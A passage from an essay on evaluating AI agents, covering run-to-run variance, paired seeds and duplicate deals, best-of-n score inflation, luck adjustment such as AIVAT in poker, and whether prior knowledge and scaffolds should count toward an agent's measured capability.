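Few tests of long tasks come near these numbers. He and colleagues ran each model on three seeds in YC-Bench, and Claude Opus 4.6 finished about $60,000 ahead of GLM-5. If the runs were independent, that lead would equal two standard errors only if each model's results had a standard deviation below about $37,000, or 3% of the average balance. Such a small spread seems very unlikely in a simulation where models go bankrupt. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) finds the same problem across public leaderboards, where close ranks often do not justify naming a winner.

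A single standard deviation can also be a poor summary. If one vending run in ten derails and the rest do well, the average describes neither kind of run. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) first measures how often a run makes a genuine attempt at the task, then how much the scores vary among the runs that do. For a vending business, that would mean reporting the share of runs that derail and the average score of the rest.

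### Shared seeds and shared cards

Pairing helps more when the paired results are more strongly correlated. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared tax policies in a simulated economy, with and without a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. One measure of inequality fell by 0.039 under the new policy. The paired analysis estimated that the true change was between −0.052 and −0.027, while the unpaired range, from the same runs, included increases.

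Two language models' NetHack scores probably won't correlate as strongly, because Sharma's two policies came from the same learning program and tended to settle into similar strategies. Pairing doesn't help if the correlation is zero, and it makes the error larger if the correlation is negative. But it takes no extra games to try. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) compared its agents on the same 3,402 seeded games, with the same starting characters.

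Card players have long used duplicate deals for the same purpose. Two players or teams play the same cards from opposite seats, so a strong hand helps each side once. On its poker ladder for language models, Softmax plays each shuffled deck twice and rotates the seats by half a table in between, so the luck of the deal cancels over the two games.

An agent's seat can also affect its score. *Adapting Rules of Official International Mahjong for Online Players* (2026) found that mahjong programs ranked differently when they kept their seats than when they switched, because moving first is an advantage. In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), a set of board games, the simple programs used for comparison faced the same opponents with the same random seeds, and each played every seat twice.

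But the same seed does not guarantee the same luck. Many programs take all their random numbers from one list, in order. If agent A fights a rat that agent B avoids, the fight uses up a few numbers, and later events in A's game get different numbers from those in B's. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated epidemic. Adding a placebo vaccine changes who falls ill, because checking whether the vaccine worked uses up a random number. The paper proposes computing each random number from the seed and the identity of the event, so that the same event always gets the same draw.

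*What is seeding?* describes this problem in Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup, a dungeon game similar to NetHack. Older versions used one list of random numbers for both play and map-making, so any different action could lead to a completely different dungeon further down. The developers gave each its own list and let the game build the whole dungeon in advance. In a game without these changes, paired agents may share little more than the first level.

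### Why a best run misleads

GPT-5.2 averaged 2.56% in NetHack with the hobbyist scaffold Glyphbox, but the best of its 37 games reached 12.56%, almost five times the average. Its best score would probably have been lower with fewer games.

If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of n runs is the average plus a number of standard deviations that grows with n. It is about 1.16 for five runs, 1.87 for 20, 2.13 for 37 and 2.51 for 100. For the two agents above:

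| Runs | Expected best, agent A (average 30) | Expected best, agent B (average 26) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 26 |
| 5 | 44 | 40 |
| 20 | 52 | 48 |
| 37 | 56 | 52 |
| 100 | 60 | 56 |

Agent B's best score from 20 runs will usually be higher than agent A's best score from five. A developer who tries many versions of an agent and reports only the best one's score gets the same boost. In a simulation in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), this inflated the score by 1.5 points with three versions and by 4.0 points with 50.

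NetHack scores do not follow a bell curve, since most games end early and a few go deep. A more general calculation starts with the chance p that a single game reaches some high score:

chance that the best of n games reaches it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent reaches 12% in one game out of 37 on average, it has a 13% chance of doing so at least once in five games and a 64% chance in 37 games. GPT-6 Astra's 20.61% on *BALROG*'s leaderboard was its best score in only five games, so comparing it with Glyphbox's best score in 37 games understates Astra's lead.

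The best run's score is a fair measure if the user will also run the agent several times and keep the best result. *Identical Runs, Different Results* found that a few attempts are enough to pick a good piece of code, if someone first checks that each attempt followed the rules. EBR-bench's best-of-two rule is a mild case of best-run scoring, since every model gets two tries.

### Taking the luck out of a result

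Pairing cancels luck that two agents share. Luck adjustment instead estimates how lucky one agent was and subtracts it.

Backgammon shows the idea well because the odds of each roll are known. A player's equity is the number of points the player can expect to win from a position. Suppose a player's equity is 0.10 before a roll, averaged over all 36 possible rolls. The dice come up well, and the best move now has an equity of 0.45. The luck of that roll is 0.45 − 0.10 = +0.35. If the player then chooses a worse move with an equity of 0.38, the lost 0.07 is an error and stays in the score. At the end, the program adds up the luck from both players' rolls and subtracts it:

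adjusted result = actual result − sum of [ value after the event − average value over everything that could have happened ]

A player who wins one point with a total luck of +1.2 has an adjusted result of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The free program GNU Backgammon reports this figure for each match, calculated from the total luck and the actual result (*Overall rating*). It marks a roll as "very lucky" if the roll raises equity by more than 0.6 relative to the average (*Luck analysis*).

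The adjustment needs estimates of how good each position is, and these will be partly wrong. As long as the odds are right, wrong estimates make the adjusted scores less precise but don't bias their average. Suppose a coin flip wins 10 points on heads and loses 10 on tails, but the program estimates only 6 each way. After heads it subtracts 6, leaving +4, and after tails it adds 6, leaving −4. The swings shrink from 10 to 4, and the average is still zero, as it should be. If the program had the signs backwards, the swings would grow to 16, but the average would still be zero.

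### AIVAT and the poker table

Poker is harder to adjust because good players also randomize their choices and hide their cards. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) deals with both, but needs the full strategy of at least one player. It corrects for that player's random choices as it would for dice rolls. It also replaces the cards the player held with an average over all the cards they could have held, given the same betting.

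In a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation per hand from 26.0 chips to 8.1. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of hands, so matching this precision without AIVAT would take about ten times as many hands. Correcting for the cards alone cut the standard deviation only to 21.3.

How much the standard deviation falls depends on the quality of the estimates. In a tiny version of poker, where the estimates were almost exact, it fell by 99.8% when two copies of the same strategy played each other. It fell by 75% against an opponent that called or raised at random.

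Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, used AIVAT to test language models against a superhuman poker program, with 5,000 hands per model. They measured results in big blinds per 100 hands. A big blind is a forced bet and the usual unit in poker, and a strong professional wins about 5 per 100 hands.

| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips actually won | +29.05 | −26.34 |
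| After averaging over the opponent's possible cards | +5.52 | −25.98 |
| Luck of the cards, to subtract | +9.59 | −11.36 |
| Luck in the opponent's random choices, to subtract | +13.77 | +1.42 |
| Adjusted result | −17.84 | −16.04 |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 both used the Extra High reasoning setting. Measured by chips won, GPT-5.4 beat one of the best poker programs in the world by a wide margin and finished 55 big blinds ahead of GPT-5.3. After adjustment, GPT-5.4 lost to the program, and the two models were 1.8 big blinds apart with a standard error of about 4.8, so the adjusted results don't show which is better. Claude Opus 4.6 also went from a win of 20.94 to a loss of 20.35 after adjustment.

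Estimates of how much AIVAT helps differ. Provost and colleagues report that it cuts the number of hands needed tenfold, and *PokerSkill* (2026), which tested language-model agents against the same program, reports a thirtyfold cut. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) found a median 54-fold reduction in variance across 15 language-model agents and 71,439 hands. The larger figures fit GPT-5.4's result better. If the reduction were only tenfold, the raw result would have been about four standard errors from the adjusted one, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

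*PokerSkill* estimates that without the adjustment, testing one agent to the same precision would take 150,000 hands and cost between $10,500 and $45,000.

Luck adjustment can give false results if the evaluator tunes the estimates after seeing the data. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, deliberately did this with 10,000 hands played by the poker program Pluribus and human professionals. They made every player appear to win about 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because players win chips from each other. They could also make each player appear to have lost. Fixing the estimates before looking at the data prevents this. Pluribus lost chips overall in that experiment, but a proper luck adjustment with AIVAT still showed that it was better than the professionals.

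Evaluators can also mistake luck for a real difference if they check the results repeatedly and stop when they look good. Li and colleagues simulated comparisons with no real difference and found that an evaluator who stopped at the first favorable check would declare one 61% of the time. They use wider confidence intervals that stay valid however often someone checks.

Language-model poker tournaments have handled luck in different ways. Softmax uses duplicate deals. In the PokerBattle.ai tournament, OpenAI's o3 came first of nine models over 3,799 hands, according to tbreak's *openai o3 wins ai poker tournament*. If those hands varied as much as Burch and colleagues' did, the standard error of a model's unadjusted win rate would be about 21 big blinds per 100 hands, even if it had played every hand. That is four times what a strong professional wins. Google DeepMind's Game Arena held a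 two-player poker tournament in February 2026, and Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, wrote that models "must overcome the luck of the deal". Both good play and playing enough hands help a model do that.

### Luck in a dungeon or a shop

An evaluator who wanted to adjust a NetHack score for luck would need the odds of each random event and an estimate of how good each position is. The odds are in the public source code, but the evaluator would have to record every random draw, and a game contains an enormous number of them. Estimating how good a position is is harder. BALROG's progression formula could serve as a crude estimate, but it depends only on depth and experience level, so it would not count finding a powerful wand as luck. A program trained on other games to predict the final score from the whole position would work better.

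The designers of a business simulation know the chance of rain, which affects sales, but nobody knows the odds of each reply a simulated supplier might give to a haggling e-mail. Li and colleagues point out that an evaluator can still correct a score for luck in some events and skip others, provided the choice to skip an event does not depend on how it turned out.

Luck from the model's own sampling is difficult to correct for in either setting. AIVAT would need the probability of every action the model might have taken, which is hard to calculate because a language model reasons at length before acting, and that reasoning could have gone many ways. Provost and colleagues avoided this problem by using the opponent's known strategy, but a dungeon has no such opponent. An evaluator could estimate the probabilities by sampling the same decision many times, but this would require many more calls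 to the model.

Judging luck by eye is also risky, because good play often looks like luck. An agent that enters a fight with full health and an escape scroll will survive more ambushes, but someone reading the log may call its survival lucky. Or suppose an agent runs a vending business, and each supplier has a 20% chance of being cheap. An agent that writes to three suppliers finds a cheap one 49% of the time, and an agent that writes to one finds it 20% of the time. An evaluator who discounts every run with a "lucky" supplier would penalize the first agent for contacting more suppliers.

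The formula avoids this mistake because it defines luck as the difference between an agent's gain and the gain expected after that agent's own choices. When the first agent finds a cheap supplier, its luck is $1,000 − $488 = $512, so its adjusted gain is $488. The second agent's luck is $800, so its adjusted gain is $200. The $288 difference between the adjusted gains is the value of sending two more e-mails.

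## Should prior knowledge count as part of an agent's capability?

People disagree about whether prior knowledge should count as part of an agent's capability, even when they agree on how much of a score it explains. Few would credit an agent for getting a good supplier by luck, but an agent that remembers a winning strategy will probably win again.

### Skill that developers can buy

The best-known argument for discounting prior knowledge is in Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can make a system as skilled as they like at one task by building in knowledge or supplying enough practice data. Chollet's example is a table that stores good actions for a huge number of situations and, in a new situation, returns the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game, but it would be useless in a different game.

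Human experts also rely on what they have memorized, but Chollet argues that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that also work elsewhere. A machine can play well without such abilities. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but couldn't do anything beyond similar board games.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how much the tasks require it to generalize. Leaving out the weights for how valuable each task is, and assuming a single course of practice, one task contributes

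skill × G / (P + E)

P, for priors, is the share of the task's shortest solution program that is already in the system at the start. E is the relevant new information the system receives during practice, on the same scale. G, the generalization difficulty, is the share of the solution that comes neither from the initial system nor from the simplest program that handles the practice situations.

Suppose agents A and B both end up with a skill of 1 at running a vending business, so an outcome score would rate them equally. A started with 90% of the solution. G can't exceed 1 − P, or 0.1 for A, because it covers only what the initial system lacks. The task therefore adds at most 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, to A's intelligence. B started with 20% of the solution, gained 0.4 from practice and had a G of 0.5, so the task adds 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83, to B's.

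Knowledge unrelated to the task barely lowers the score in this formula, so a model that knows a lot about medieval history isn't penalized for it when running a vending business. But nobody can compute the length of a shortest program exactly, and Chollet accepts that measuring priors in full is impractical.

Chollet also says that other definitions of intelligence may be valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, questions whether the everyday concept of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skill, but says it is hard to deny that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. This weaker claim is enough for a benchmark designer.

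### From the definition to a leaderboard

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the quantities nobody can compute with ones that an evaluator can control or count. Its designers try to keep relevant priors low by inventing unfamiliar games. They define the required skill as finishing a level and measure experience by the number of actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes intelligence as the rate at which a player converts information from the environment into a working strategy. The preview counts only a person's first run at a game, so that the comparison with AI measures learning and not memory.

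The foundation also wants its official leaderboard to exclude systems specially prepared for the test. *ARC-AGI-3* rules out tuning a system to the public games or preparing it for this type of game in general, whether by training on artificial lookalikes or by writing suitable strategies into the scaffold. Ideally, a system would come to the test like a person who has never heard of the benchmark. The foundation can enforce these rules for scaffolds, because it chooses the one it uses, but it can't inspect what a developer trained a model on.

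### What an employer or a risk assessor needs

Chollet concedes that measuring skill is "perfectly appropriate" when people only want the system to do the task. A shop owner who wants a profitable vending machine has no reason to care whether the agent worked out its prices or read about them. Owners likewise pay an experienced manager more than a clever beginner largely because of what the manager already knows.

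The argument is stronger for someone judging how much harm a system could do. An agent that breaks into a computer with an attack it read about does the same damage as one that invented the attack, so subtracting remembered knowledge from its score would understate the danger. (Remembered attacks stop working once people repair the weakness, so someone forecasting next year's risk should also ask whether the agent can find new ones.)

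Some benchmark designers accept part of this view. Tan and colleagues present their Kaggle results as the performance of a system, including whatever its model already knows. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps a separate community leaderboard for specially built scaffolds. It doesn't normally check those scores and warns against treating them as progress toward general intelligence, but it says better scaffolds are economically valuable because they let people automate more tasks.

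However, an agent that gained its skill through practice can still fail its user. OpenAI Five, a program that played the team game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. An employer would want to know about that sort of weakness, which the win over the professionals didn't reveal.

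### Valid for which claim?

Psychologists who design exams have terms for this dispute. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats validity as a question about the inferences people draw from scores. The construct is the ability a test is supposed to measure, and construct-irrelevant variance means differences in scores that come from something else. For example, if a mathematics exam has wordy questions, some of the differences between students' scores reflect how well they read. The opposite fault is construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out part of the ability. *Unified validity and threats*, a textbook chapter, stresses that validity is a matter of degree.

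Prior knowledge is irrelevant variance for some claims and part of the construct for others. Knowing the wholesale price of a can of soda is part of being able to run a shop, but has nothing to do with being able to plan in an unfamiliar domain. The same bank balance can therefore be good evidence that an agent can run this shop and poor evidence that it can plan.

Recent papers apply this reasoning to AI. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) says that validity must be shown "for the claim and use at issue". Its example is a program that accurately detected diabetic eye disease in stored photographs. That result supports a claim about reading such photographs, but using the program in a clinic requires further evidence. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue that a claim needs stronger evidence the further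 it goes beyond what the test measured. They object to claims of general reasoning that rest on exam questions.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found widespread gaps in the arguments that they measure what they are supposed to.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a score supports a claim about a capability only if success required that capability. An agent that wins with a remembered strategy may not have needed to plan, so under this rule its win isn't evidence of planning. Applied strictly, the rule would disqualify most outcome scores as evidence of any single ability, since an agent can often make up for weak planning with knowledge or good tools. The rule is more useful as a warning that agents can score well in many ways that don't require the capability in question.

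Epoch AI banned an overpowered card from EBR-bench because it wanted the score to support a claim about learning.

### One remembered strategy, two markets

Suppose agent A remembers that large orders earn a discount in a vending simulation, so it buys in bulk from the first week. Agent B remembers nothing useful. Then the designers change the market so that large orders cost more per item, and A keeps placing them for months. The scores are invented:

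| Agent | Usual market | Changed market |
|---|---|---|
| A, remembers a winning strategy | $15,000 | $3,000 |
| B, remembers nothing useful | $8,000 | $7,000 |

Someone who discounts prior knowledge would learn little about A's intelligence from the $15,000. The $3,000 is more informative, but Chollet would also want to know how much practice A needs to do well in the changed market. *On the Measure of Intelligence* proposes this kind of test for game-playing programs. An independent arbiter writes variants of a game that the developers haven't seen, and scores the program by how much experience it needs to reach a set skill level in each. New levels of the same game are not enough, so a program trained on Dota 2 might have to learn League of Legends, a different game of the same type. If A recovered within one more simulated year and B needed five to improve as much, A would be the better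 learner despite its $3,000.

An employer in the usual market should choose A. If the market changes with probability p, A earns 15,000 − 12,000p on average and B earns 8,000 − 1,000p, so A is the better choice until p reaches 7,000 / 11,000, or about 64%. The more likely a change is, the more reason an employer has to care about adaptation.

An evaluator who starts from the claim would accept the $15,000 as evidence that A can run a shop under the usual rules. The changed market doesn't cleanly measure A's planning either, because false memories may have lowered its score, as with the altered Minecraft recipes. B lost only $1,000, which suggests that the new rules are not much harder and that most of A's loss comes from what it remembers.

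If a score only has to be valid for a particular claim, an evaluator can make the job too easy by choosing a narrow claim. "A can run this shop, in this simulator, under these rules" does little more than restate the score. That isn't enough for an employer, who wants to know how A would do with next year's shop or a real one. Every use of a score therefore assumes that the agent's skill will carry over to some new situation, and the dispute is about how different that situation is.

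### Is the scaffold part of the agent?

An agent's knowledge can be stored in its model's weights or in its scaffold. Advice to choose Mudkip helps a Pokémon agent whether the model remembers it or reads it in a guidebook that a programmer supplied. An evaluator who counts the memory but excludes the guidebook needs a reason to treat them differently.

Chollet's reason is that a program written by hand for one task shows the programmer's intelligence, and the program itself is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. *ARC-AGI-3* reports some evidence that this kind of help doesn't carry over to other tasks. Researchers built scaffolds while looking at three of the public games, and the foundation then tested them on all the public games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another, it scored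 0.0% with or without the scaffold. The paper describes this split between very high and very low scores as a pattern but gives figures for only these two games.

The 97.1% also shows that the model could play that game well once it had help. Duke's scaffold let the model write code to search its own history, which is a general ability rather than a tip about one game. The boundary between model and scaffold also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* itself notes that step-by-step reasoning began as an outside technique wrapped around GPT-3 and was later built into o1 by OpenAI. A developer may also run tools on its own servers, where the foundation can't see them, so a rule against scaffolds partly depends on who runs the software.

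Comparisons with people support both answers. Law exams and job interviews give candidates very little help, although the job itself comes with colleagues and reference books. But taking away an agent's memory software may be more like switching off part of a person's brain than taking away a reference book. A scaffold that contains the complete list of winning moves clearly goes too far, since it leaves nothing to test. One sensible way to draw the line is to check whether the scaffold also helps on tasks its builders had never seen.

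*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* gives an exact condition for the cases in between:

D(claimed) ⊆ D(model)

D(claimed) is the set of decisions that the score is supposed to measure, and D(model) is the set that the scaffold leaves to the model. Every decision in D(claimed) must also be in D(model). The researchers found that their own benchmark, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable source, broke this rule. The scaffold itself retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 points, and a script with no language model got 96.8.

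When the researchers gave these decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the true ones, eight models scored between 0 and 0.974 out of 1. Some of the zeros may reflect trouble with writing out every record, which the models now also had to do. If a benchmark fails the condition, its designers can either let the model make the decisions or relabel the score as the performance of a whole system.

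The condition doesn't rule out remembered strategies, because a model that recalls one still makes all the decisions itself. A score can therefore result entirely from the model's own decisions and still be poor evidence that the model can plan.

Zhang and colleagues, who want evaluators to disclose their scaffolds, point out that people read the same agent score as a measure of the model, of progress in the field or of the product they might use. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Which score is more useful depends on whether someone wants to compare models or choose a product, as with the two sets of results that ARC Prize reports for GPT-6 Astra.

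### No test is free of priors

"Any test of intelligence is going to involve prior knowledge," Chollet writes. A learner that assumes nothing about the world can't learn anything from data. Chollet proposes listing the priors a test relies on and comparing only systems with similar priors. The original ARC puzzles rely on only a few ideas that psychologists think people are born with, and Chollet admits that the exact list is an open question.

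Language models don't fit this plan well. The 2019 paper says that systems with more extensive priors should not take such a test, and every large language model knows far more than an infant. ARC-AGI-3 is instead designed to make the extra knowledge useless, which works only if the games are unfamiliar to the model.

It is also unclear which knowledge to discount. Chollet counts strategies for learning as part of intelligence and controls for facts about the world, but accepts that the boundary is subjective. Suppose an agent in a new game changes one thing at a time to see what each action does. It may have learned this habit from descriptions of experiments, in the same training that taught it facts such as the price of soda. Discounting everything a model learned in training would therefore also discount its ability to learn. Chollet's position is defensible only if the discount is limited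 to knowledge specific to the task.

### Does a knowledge-free score predict useful work?

A score has predictive validity if it correlates with a later outcome that people care about, such as performance in real use. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists this among the kinds of evidence an agent benchmark needs. A test that excludes acquired knowledge could have low predictive validity, because most jobs depend on knowledge. In Messick's terms, the test would underrepresent the ability to do the job.

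Chollet said in 2019 that nobody had established the validity of the original ARC puzzles, and he called his claims about a future solver highly speculative. The main argument for expecting the puzzles to predict usefulness was that similar intelligence tests predict how well people do at a wide range of tasks. That link may well not hold for machines, whose abilities need not rise and fall together as people's do.

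*ARC-AGI-3* offers some historical evidence. Language models improved on many other tests between 2019 and 2024 but did poorly on the first ARC puzzles. ARC scores rose only when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering, and coding agents became widely useful in the following year. According to the paper, no other benchmark at the time pinpointed that change. This is a single episode, though, and the benchmark's makers picked it out afterwards.

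But the same paper says that current models can automate work in fields where they have enough knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly. If that is right, a test that excludes knowledge leaves out one of the two things that determine where a model is useful.

Scores on business simulations don't closely match scores on unfamiliar games either. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's Standard scaffold, but Astra earned far more in Vending-Bench 2. Two models and one simulated shop are weak evidence, but the reversal shows why an employer shouldn't assume that the model that does better on unfamiliar games will also be better at running a shop.

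Knowledge-free tests also give conflicting results. Inkling 2 Small did well on ARC-AGI-2's static puzzles and very badly on ARC-AGI-3's games, although both are meant to measure how well a system handles novelty. Testing theorists would call this weak convergent validity, meaning that two measures of related abilities don't agree. Discriminant validity requires that a test not correlate with measures of unrelated abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks.

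Even a large study could mislead, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate across several years of releases. A fairer test would compare models released at about the same time and check whether adding a knowledge-free score to an ordinary knowledge-heavy benchmark better predicts how well they do real jobs. Epoch AI does something similar for EBR-bench, charting each model's score against the score predicted by Epoch's general capability index. The chart shows which models play *Earthborne Rangers* better than expected, but it doesn't measure how well they do at a job.
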